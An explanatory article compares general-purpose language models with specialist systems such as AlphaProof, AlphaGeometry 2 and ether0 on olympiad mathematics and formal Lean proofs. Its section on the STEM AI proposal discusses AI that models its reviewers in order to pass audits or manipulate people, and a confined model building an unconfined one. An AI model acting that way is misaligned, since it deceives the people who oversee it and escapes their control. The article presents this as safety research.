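# General-purpose AI models and specialist systems in mathematics and science

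## What are general-purpose models, specialist systems and domain restriction?

A general-purpose model is a language model, such as GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, trained on text and code from many fields and meant for many tasks. A specialist system has an architecture, training data or search procedure built for a single task or field, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or proving theorems. Domain restriction means limiting an AI's training, knowledge or permitted use to one field, usually for safety.

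Some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that know a great deal of science and mathematics but very little about people, in the hope that they would be less able to deceive or manipulate anyone. The proposal is attractive only if these systems are still good at science. Comparisons of general-purpose models with specialist systems have become part of the evidence on that question. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, general-purpose models reached gold-medal level in 2025, a year after two specialist systems from Google DeepMind had together reached silver.

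### How developers build a general-purpose model

General-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths, called weights, to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of these models into stages.

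Pre-training is the first stage of training and uses the most computing power. Developers give the network billions or trillions of examples, from which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

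Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples. A developer might train a general model further on a large collection of radiological images.

Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model produces its own answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. People can supply the scores, or a program can, where a task has answers that a program can check. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, used a common version of the method. For each problem the model writes a group of answers. In most of their training, an answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and properly formatted, and 0 otherwise. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

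A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the three wrong ones get about −0.6 each. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem. Narayanan and colleagues report that such uninformative groups can make up 90% of a training batch. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a model that already solves some of the problems some of the time, which is one reason the later stages depend so much on the earlier ones.

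Developers then put the trained model inside a larger program called a scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory, feedback and repeated attempts so that it can plan, test an idea and try again. The same model can score quite differently in two scaffolds, so a score on a hard problem reflects both the model and its scaffold.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training) and from using more computing power when the model runs. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning well because programs can check the answers. A current general-purpose model may therefore have had extensive targeted training in the fields where it is compared with specialist systems. It still counts as general-purpose because the term describes the breadth of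 its training and intended use.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has an unusually strict form of automatic checking. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks every step of a proof. The user states a theorem in Lean's formal language. The user or an AI then applies tactics, small programs that each change the current list of known facts and remaining goals, until no goals remain. For example, a tactic in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) introduces p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 greater than 1, which is the first step in the textbook proof that for any n there is a larger prime.

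The tactics together produce a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. A small program called the kernel then checks the term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the system's soundness. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but if it produces an invalid one, the kernel will reject it.

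This makes Lean a good source of rewards for reinforcement learning, since a persuasive but wrong argument gets no reward. For proofs in ordinary language, the graders are either people, who are slow, or other models, which make mistakes. Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if someone mistranslates a problem from English into Lean, the kernel will still certify a proof of the wrong theorem.

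### Four ways to specialise

The word "specialist" covers systems that have little in common. Developers can specialise a system's architecture, its training data, its post-training or its scaffold.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, has an architecture specialized for that task. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network designed around evolutionary, physical and geometric constraints on proteins. The network takes a protein's amino acid sequence and the aligned sequences of related proteins as input, and outputs three-dimensional coordinates for the protein's atoms. It keeps a table of the relations between every pair of amino acids and updates the table by considering amino acids in groups of three, because the distances among any three points must be consistent with one another to fit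 into a single three-dimensional shape. A network with this design cannot write an essay or prove a theorem.

Developers can train a much more ordinary network on specialized data. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind prover that Hubert and colleagues describe, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its developers pre-trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, whereas they would have trained a general-purpose model on material from many fields.

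Special post-training starts from a finished general model. Narayanan and colleagues, at the research organisation FutureHouse, took Mistral-Small-24B, a general language model with 24 billion parameters, and turned it into a chemistry model called ether0 without any additional pre-training on chemistry. They used 640,730 problems across 375 tasks, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula or finding a reaction that yields a desired product. The work went in steps:

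- They fine-tuned the model on 14,021 short reasoning examples, which they derived from the answers of another general model, DeepSeek-R1.
- They trained seven separate versions by reinforcement learning, each on its own group of related tasks.
- They collected correct answers from those seven versions and fine-tuned a single model on them.
- They gave that single model a last round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks at once.

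The product is a science-tuned language model: a language model with extra training on scientific text or data.

Finally, developers can leave a general-purpose model unchanged and specialise the software around it. AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses general Gemini models inside a specialised search procedure to discover algorithms. The models write and revise candidate programs, automatic tests score them, and the scaffold keeps the best for further revision.

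People draw the line between general-purpose and specialist systems in different places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both AlphaEvolve and AlphaFold 3, AlphaFold's successor, as general-purpose AI. It includes AlphaFold 3 because users can adapt models of diverse biological molecules to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. This usage is sensible in a survey of risks but less helpful for asking what broad training contributes, because all of those tasks lie within molecular biology and AlphaFold 3's training did not also cover unrelated subjects such as law and history. Under the narrower definition, which requires broad training in text and code, AlphaFold 3 is a specialist system.

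Most real systems also mix the four. AlphaProof combines special training data with its own search procedure and reinforcement learning. Hubert and colleagues also used a general model, a fine-tuned version of Gemini, to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to practise on. ether0 relies even more on a general model, since its training started from a Mistral model that already had general pre-training. A specialist system need not be domain-restricted, because its developers want it to be good at one thing and usually have no reason to keep other knowledge out.

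### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a plan that Hubinger called STEM AI, which aims to keep a model from learning about anything outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Developers would train the model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internal workings, to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. A model with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people.

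Hubinger cites an earlier essay for the reasons behind this. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system, and human reviewers who examine the design and like it. If the AI knows about transit and nothing about the reviewers, their approval is good evidence that the design is sound. If the AI also has an accurate model of what the reviewers approve of, the design may only look sound, and the audit is no longer independent of the design. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with accurate models of people is only a small step away from one that manipulates them, so an ordinary programming mistake could do more harm.

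They acknowledge three difficulties with building systems that don't model humans. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who wrote them. It is also unclear how anyone would specify useful tasks for a system that cannot work out what people want. Finally, modelling humans might be the best way to perform well on some tasks, in which case leaving it out would make the system worse at them.

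Hubinger has doubts about the safety case too. He thinks it likely that the most capable STEM AIs would, in the limit, have goals that put them at odds with humans, and he notes that a model confined to its sandbox could still build an unconfined one. But developers must also have a reason to adopt a safety proposal, so he distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness.

Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train AI in the proposed way without losing that lead. For STEM AI, Hubinger said this depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with areas such as language and robotics. He saw real progress in theorem proving and protein folding, but left open how well those techniques would scale to difficult problems.

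Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger considers this one of the biggest sticking points for STEM AI, since confinement to STEM could massively limit its uses. But he suggests that purely scientific advances could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could cure major illnesses. STEM AI might be perfectly acceptable to someone who wants those benefits, but not to someone who wants the first advanced AI to help make the second one safe. Aligning an AI with people requires thinking about humans, and STEM AI's safety depends on its not doing so at all. Hubinger worries that it would speed up technology, including the building of more powerful AI, without matching progress on safety. For narrow systems more broadly, he says that much depends on whether truly general ones are feasible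 and economically necessary, and he refers readers to the researcher Eric Drexler for a fuller analysis.

Readers of the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* disagreed about whether the two kinds of competitiveness are distinct. One commenter argued that if more training always improves performance, then "not good enough" only ever means "not trained for long enough", and the only difference left is the rate at which spending turns into ability. Another replied that most training methods eventually level off, and gave the game-playing program AlphaZero as an example. A third pointed out that developers pay for training once, whereas poor performance is a disadvantage every time the system is used. The disagreement matters for a science-only AI because a developer could use more computing power to make up for the lack of broad training if that lack only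 slows the AI's progress, but not if it limits how capable the AI can become.

### In-domain and out-of-domain cost

Restricting an AI system to one field can make it less capable within that field, which is an in-domain loss, and can prevent it from doing work outside the field, which is an out-of-domain loss. Suppose a developer confines an AI to chemistry. If the AI then proposes worse ways of making a drug than an unrestricted AI built with the same resources, that is an in-domain loss. Its inability to draft the patent application or negotiate with the supplier is an out-of-domain loss.

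Hubinger's assessment of performance is almost entirely about the limits of a STEM-only model outside its domain, namely its narrow range of uses and its inability to help with alignment. When he discusses training, he compares STEM and language as rival subjects for machine learning, but does not consider whether training on language might make a model better at STEM. He was writing in May 2020, when he could still use GPT-2 as his example of a successful predictive model.

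Restricting a model's training to science could make it worse at science. Research involves reading, planning, programming and following an argument, and a model may pick up parts of these skills from text that has nothing to do with science. But a model trained only on science does not use up capacity on subjects like celebrity news, and a structure like AlphaFold's may capture regularities that a model could not learn from any amount of prose. These considerations do not establish how much the restriction harms performance in science, or whether it does so at all.

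Contests between general-purpose models and specialist systems provide evidence only about this in-domain disadvantage, because both sides are judged only on problems from one field. AlphaFold obviously cannot write a contract, but its results on proteins don't reflect that. Similarly, a gold medal in mathematics doesn't show how much society would lose if its most capable AI could not work on law or on the alignment of other AIs.

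Contests between general-purpose models and specialist systems give only indirect evidence of how much domain restriction hurts performance, even within the specialist's own domain. The competitors usually differ in size, computing power, date and scaffold as well as in breadth of training, so a general model may win for reasons largely unrelated to breadth. A loss for a system like ether0 is particularly hard to interpret, because ether0 itself had general pre-training. The cleanest test would compare two models on scientific problems, identical except that one was trained without the non-scientific material.

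When a general-purpose model matches or beats a specialist system in that system's own domain, how much of its success comes from the breadth of its training? How much scientific ability would an AI lose if its developers removed that breadth?

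## How did general models overtake specialist systems at the Mathematical Olympiad?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The problems are new every year, so the contest is a fair test for any AI system whose training ends before they are released.

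Specialist systems reached medal standard first, in 2024, and general-purpose models exceeded their score in 2025. The two groups were tested on different problems, while AI systems of every kind were improving quickly. Any conclusion about breadth therefore depends on how each system worked and how much help it had.

### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2, from Google DeepMind, solves only plane geometry problems. It combines a language model, which proposes additions to the diagram, with a symbolic engine, which uses fixed rules to derive new facts from known ones. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two parts work together.

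Someone first translates the problem into a small formal language. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, they write the goal as `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between the lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. The engine then starts from the given facts and applies its rules until they yield nothing new. If the goal is among the results, the proof is complete.

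Hard problems usually need a point that is not in the original diagram, and the engine's rules cannot supply one. The language model proposes such a point, and the engine runs again with the enlarged diagram. Many searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove. Problem 4 of the 2024 contest asked for a proof that angles KIL and XPY add up to 180°. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI that made AEB a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which led to the conclusion.

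The language model had the same architecture as Gemini, but its developers trained it from scratch on synthetic geometry problems, so it had none of Gemini's general knowledge.

The system can attempt only problems that its formal language can express. The first AlphaGeometry's language could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues raised this to 88% by adding new kinds of statement, including equations between angles, which problem 4 of 2024 required. The remaining 12% involve three-dimensional figures, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. The developers also rewrote the engine, which cut the average time for a test on 25 problems from nearly 20 minutes to about 3.4 seconds. Overall, the share of the 2000–2024 problems that the system solved rose from 54% to 84%. Much of this progress came from people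 noticing gaps in the system's language or rules and filling them by hand.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof worked on the other five problems. It is built around a network with 3 billion parameters, which takes the current state of a Lean proof as input and outputs a list of tactics to try next and an estimate of how many steps remain. Hubert and colleagues measure the computation used for training in TPU-days (one of Google's AI chips running for a day). After pre-training on code and mathematics, the work had three stages.

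- They fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 examples of a proof state and the tactic that a person had chosen there. The examples came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics. This took only about 10 TPU-days.
- They had a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro produce the 80 million or so Lean statements for practice, at a cost of about 100,000 TPU-days.
- They trained the network by reinforcement learning on those statements for about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

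To train the translator, experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team then had the model practise on problems with a known good translation. A low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the model's translation was logically equivalent to the expert's, and each success became a new training example. The finished translator correctly translated 60% of a set of 50 IMO problems on its first attempt. Its success rate was 81.3% in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Its mistakes mattered less than these figures suggest, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or refuting.

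During reinforcement learning, a scheduling program assigned statements to AlphaProof and chose at random whether it should prove or disprove each one. The program more often chose statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts and failed on others. Every tactic earned a reward of −1, so shorter proofs scored higher. When a tactic split the goal into several parts, the score depended on the longest part. AlphaProof trained only on proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified.

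The network alone seldom finds a long proof, so AlphaProof searches a tree of possible proofs. At each state s, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) × π(a|s)^(1/τ) × √(total visits to all tactics at s) / (visits to a + 1)

Q estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. It equals 0.99 to the power n − 1, where n is the estimated number of steps left, so it is about 0.91 with ten steps to go and 0.61 with fifty. The other term is larger for tactics that the search has tried less often. Its weight c(s) starts near zero and grows with the number of visits, so the search favours tactics with a high Q at first and tries others if those fail. π is the probability that the network gives the tactic. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, τ is 200, which makes differences in probability almost irrelevant in this term. The network's probabilities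 matter mainly because they determine which tactics enter the tree.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it receives the problem, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and statements that might serve as steps in its proof. Up to 15 rounds of further variation produce hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on these variants and the original problem, which specialises it for that one problem.

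Hubert and colleagues tested how much the extra computing power helped on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Average computing power per problem | All | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| 50 TPU-days, test-time learning | 53.9 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
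| 500 TPU-days, test-time learning | 58.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 |

AlphaProof uses 360,000 times as much computing power in the last row as in the first, but still fails on about four in five combinatorics problems. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had poorer practice material there.

### The silver medal in 2024

The team froze AlphaProof before the 2024 problems came out. Lean experts then translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. They were unable to translate problem 5, on combinatorics, on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved.

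Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. A proof in Lean needs a definite statement, so the team had the public Gemini 1.5 Pro guess 500 answers to each problem. The right answer was always among them. AlphaProof quickly refuted 99% of the wrong guesses for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. It then needed two to three days of test-time learning for each of the three problems it solved. Hubert and colleagues give the elapsed time for the contest problems but not the number of chips, so the TPU-days in the table do not show how much computing the contest took.

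AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Both combinatorics problems remained unsolved. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee, graded the proofs by IMO rules and gave full marks for all four, including problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. The total was 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

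The result was remarkable, but the systems did not work under contest conditions. They took longer than the nine hours students had for the whole paper, and people translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof. The systems also relied a good deal on Gemini, a general-purpose model, which translated the practice problems, guessed the answers and wrote the variants, while the specialist systems found the proofs.

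Google DeepMind also tried the 2024 problems with a different system, which was built on Gemini and worked entirely in ordinary language. The company reported "great promise" but gave no score.

### The gold medals in 2025

A year later, two general-purpose models solved Olympiad problems without formal language. OpenAI announced the first result, from an unreleased reasoning model, on 19 July 2025. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, who worked on the model. The model took the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. The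 model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points.

Google DeepMind followed two days later with an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. It too wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35 points. IMO coordinators graded its work by the same criteria as the students' solutions, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said graders found the solutions clear and precise, and most of them easy to follow. The IMO checked the solutions but did not examine the model or how Google had run it.

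Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6, on which only six of the 630 students got full marks. Each model scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Twenty-six students scored higher, including five with perfect scores.

OpenAI's score came from graders the company arranged, not from the IMO. In Willison's post on Google's result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), Noam Brown of OpenAI explains that the IMO had invited the company to a formal contest in Lean about two months earlier. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said that nobody offered it an official contest in that format. Grading arranged by the company is weaker evidence than grading by the IMO. But OpenAI also published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them, and the result matched one that the IMO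 had certified.

The main technical obstacle had been rewarding correct proofs during training, since Lean cannot check a proof written in ordinary prose. Brown said that OpenAI had developed new techniques for training models on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Sheryl Hsu, also on the team, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that one reason for the success was the ability to grade outputs that aren't single answers. Neither described the techniques in detail.

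The team also let the model work for much longer. Brown said it thought for hours, whereas o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had thought for seconds. Hsu said the extra time brought surprising gains near the end of the project.

Because the general models worked in ordinary language, no one had to translate the problems into Lean. A problem like the fifth of 2024, which is hard to state in Lean, was no harder to enter than any other. But Lean no longer guaranteed that the proofs were correct, so people had to check them. It is unclear whether the new approach also used less computing power. The companies reported how long the models ran but not how many chips they used, and a model that explores many solutions in parallel can use a great deal of computing power in 4.5 hours.

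### How general were the 2025 models?

Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that its model had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology", and credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing power when the model is used. Brown, also at OpenAI, said that it "isn't an IMO-specific model" and contrasted it with earlier game-playing systems, which researchers spent years developing to master one narrow domain.

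These claims about the method are compatible with a good deal of preparation for the contest. Scientific American reports that a team of three began aiming for the IMO a few months beforehand. Wei, who belonged to an OpenAI group called MathGen, described the project as a "mad dash". The team had an internal test set, and Wei graded at least some of the results himself. OpenAI published very little about the training, so outsiders cannot tell how many olympiad problems the model was trained on.

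Google was more open about its preparation. Luong and Lockhart write that they gave this version of Gemini additional reinforcement learning, with more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. They also gave it access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and included general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. They do not make clear whether Gemini could consult the collection during the contest or had only learned from it earlier. Willison pointed to this passage as describing the difference between the two models.

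Google's team also had experience from its specialist systems. The contributors to the 2025 entry include Yuri Chervonyi and Trieu Trinh, who led the development of AlphaGeometry 2, and several people who worked on AlphaProof. They may have used what they had learned about good training problems or common errors, although Luong and Lockhart do not say that they did.

Even with this preparation, the Gemini entry was still a general model, because the extra mathematics was added to its original broad training. Students who compete in the IMO also study past solutions and learn standard tricks. But because the model had both broad and olympiad training, its gold-medal result shows that broad training did not prevent it from becoming very good at olympiad mathematics, but not that broad training was necessary.

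Some evidence suggests that Google's methods worked outside mathematics. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached that level two months after the IMO, and they say this builds directly on the olympiad result. AlphaProof could not have entered the contest, because it only produces Lean proofs. However, programming is similar to mathematics in that its problems have definite right answers, and the version that competed may also have had special preparation.

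Hsu said that everything the OpenAI team had done was "fairly general-purpose" and that colleagues were applying it beyond mathematics. She added that it was not in GPT-5, the company's next public model. In July 2025, nobody outside OpenAI could test the model behind its claim of generality.

### Public models and formal provers in 2025

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used publicly available models. Their scaffold prompts a model to solve the problem and then improve its solution. The same model, given different instructions, strictly checks the proof and lists errors and gaps. The model then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats until the proof passes several checks in a row or the program ends the attempt.

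With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. When the models instead wrote 32 solutions to each problem and the best one was selected, they scored only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. So public models could already find most of these proofs, but they needed a way to catch their own mistakes. Huang and Yang did not train the models further, and used neither Lean nor a geometry engine.

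This is better evidence for general-purpose models than either company's announcement, because the models were ordinary products. Their makers may still have trained them extensively on mathematics, as is standard for reasoning models. GPT-5 came out in August, after the contest, so only the other two models can be assumed not to have seen the problems.

Specialist systems had also improved. Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, writes proofs in Lean and revises them in response to Lean's error messages, with a separate engine for geometry. It proved five of the six problems from 2025, although it finished one after the deadline. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, also proved five in Lean. It combines a search for Lean proofs, a language model that plans the argument informally, and a separate geometry solver.

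The usual account, in which specialists won silver and general models then won gold, compares specialists from 2024 with general models from 2025. In 2025, the best systems of each kind solved the same number of problems. The general models were more convenient because they needed no formal translation and finished in contest time, while the formal systems offered more certainty because Lean checked every step. Both formal systems also used general methods, relying on large language models for much of their reasoning.

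### Geometry after AlphaGeometry 2

*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents InternGeometry, a language model that proposes constructions and works with a symbolic engine. The engine is of the same type as AlphaGeometry's, so the comparison depends on what the language model adds. On 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, InternGeometry solved 44, including all 42 that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved. Its specialised training used about 13,000 examples, 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2's.

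The tiny number of examples suggests that a pretrained language model needs far less additional data to learn a specialised skill. But the percentage excludes what the language model learned before its geometry training, whereas AlphaGeometry 2's network was trained from scratch. InternGeometry's final training and tools also make it a specialist system. Most of the six problems it failed to solve require calculations that its symbolic engine cannot express, a limit it shares with AlphaGeometry 2.

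A much simpler program did almost as well, though on an easier comparison. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, which uses hand-written rules of thumb to choose extra points. It solved 28 of 30 older IMO problems, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs. Adding points at random solved 25, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry, so the symbolic engine must be responsible for most of that system's success and its language model for little.

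HAGeo also solved the 2024 and 2025 geometry problems within 20 seconds each. Both were fairly easy, rated 2.5 and 3.2 on a difficulty scale whose hardest band is 6 to 7. A small program built for plane geometry can still be an excellent choice for such problems, though it would be useless on the other five problems of an olympiad paper.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai in July. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 solved all six problems, for a perfect score of 42. The model comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote. It was still in testing and was the lightest in a family of three. The company said it would release the model openly "in the near future".

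Huawei also claimed a perfect score, for an AI system called Celia. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, covers both claims. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to the official scoreboard.

According to Xiaohongshu, the rules prohibited human intervention, and companies submitted their solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had a fixed time to answer. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, states that the organisers graded both companies' work, and quotes Xiaohongshu's reference to the "official" process. AFP quotes nobody from the IMO. Google's 2025 announcement included a statement from the IMO's president. The perfect scores of 2026 lack comparable public support and for now rest on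 what the companies have said, though they may well be correct.

Four other perfect scores have a weaker basis. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and to a system from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up. He reported that each scored 42 points. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers. An AI grader can overlook a gap in a persuasive proof, and one of the tested models also came from Anthropic. The tests were private and unofficial, although the scores fit the trend in the other results.

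If the scores are right, the IMO can no longer be used to rank the leading systems. Axiom Math's specialist system and three general-purpose models all got full marks in Das's test, and a harder exam might have put either the specialist or the general models ahead. The published accounts of the two Chinese systems contain almost nothing about their training, so it is even harder to tell for 2026 than for 2025 how much olympiad preparation contributed to a general model's score.

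## Do general models now beat specialised provers at machine-checked proof?

The general-purpose models that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Machine-checked proof is a harder test for them because specialist systems were built for it. Lean's syntax is strict, there are few verified proofs to learn from, and a proof fails if it cites even one theorem that doesn't exist. Most groups therefore assumed that general models would do badly without training on formal mathematics, so they trained dedicated provers on it.

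General models can beat specialised provers at machine-checked proof, but not by writing a whole proof in one go. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) report tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard olympiad problems. Its single attempts produced a valid Lean proof 0.2% of the time. With a scaffold that let it read Lean's error messages, revise its work and break problems into parts, it solved 56.7% of the problems. The best specialised prover in the comparison solved 20.0%.

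### How LEAP builds a proof

LEAP is a scaffold for general models. Kung and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave the model no extra training in Lean. It works on a goal, meaning any statement that still needs a proof, in these steps:

1. The model writes an informal proof in ordinary language and translates it into Lean. The Lean compiler checks the result.
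2. If the proof fails, the model reads the error messages, searches Lean's library for useful theorems and revises its code.
3. If revision fails too, the model plans a proof that relies on several intermediate results, or lemmas. It writes the plan in prose and then as a Lean sketch, which must prove the goal completely if the lemmas are true. Only the lemmas may contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
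4. The compiler checks the sketch, and a separate call to a language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal.
5. Each lemma becomes a new goal, and LEAP returns to the first step. Once it has proved every lemma in a plan, it has proved the original goal.

LEAP stores all the goals and plans in a shared memory. A goal can have several alternative plans. Only one has to work, but LEAP must prove every lemma in it. When two plans need the same lemma, LEAP proves it once and uses it in both. The model can also propose lemmas that no plan needs yet but that may help later. Before LEAP adds a plan, a program checks that none of the plan's lemmas depends on the goal they are meant to help prove, because that would make the argument circular.

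Kung and colleagues tested what the memory contributes by running a version of the system that could not share lemmas between plans. That version scored 73.3% on the easier problems and 40.0% on the harder ones, compared with 83.3% and 56.7% for the full system.

The language model's review in step 4 matters because Lean can confirm that a goal follows from the lemmas, but not that the lemmas are easier to prove than the goal. In one run without the review, the model unfolded the definitions in a goal, folded them back again and proposed the original statement as a new lemma. Lean accepted the sketch because a statement follows from itself, and the model repeated these steps until its budget ran out. LEAP failed on that problem in all eight attempts without the review, but needed two attempts with it.

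### Olympiad problems in Lean

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts had translated by hand. Half are in a Basic set and half in a harder Advanced set. They compared it with several other systems:

- Goedel-Prover-V2 is an open model with 32 billion parameters that its developers trained to write Lean proofs.
- Hilbert is a scaffold in which Gemini 3.1 Pro does the informal reasoning and Goedel-Prover-V2 writes Lean proofs.
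- Aristotle, the Harmonic prover that solved five Olympiad problems in 2025, is built around a model fine-tuned to search for proofs.
- Numina-Lean-Agent uses Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with added tools for Lean.

The bare models had 128 independent attempts at each problem, and their scores are pass@128, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. The other systems had two attempts, each of which could involve a long search.

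| System | Basic (%) | Advanced (%) | Solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 56.7 | 42 (70%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7 | 43.3 | 36 (60%) |
| Aristotle | 76.7 | 20.0 | 29 (48%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3 | 23.3 | 20 (33%) |
| Hilbert | 36.6 | 6.6 | 13 (22%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 20.0 | 3.3 | 7 (12%) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone | 10.0 | 0 | 3 (5%) |

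Aristotle matches Numina-Lean-Agent on the Basic set but solves fewer than half as many of the Advanced problems. The general systems also differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 42 problems in LEAP and 20 in Numina-Lean-Agent, so the scaffold has a very large effect. The model matters almost as much, since Numina-Lean-Agent solves 16 more problems when Claude Opus 4.5 replaces Gemini, although the Claude version could still consult Gemini for informal advice. LEAP's 70% is therefore the score of one good combination of model and scaffold, and an equally strong model in another scaffold could have scored below Aristotle.

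Hilbert uses the same general model as LEAP plus a specialised prover, but it solved only 13 problems, while LEAP without its shared memory solved 34. The specialised prover did not make up for whatever was weaker in Hilbert's search.

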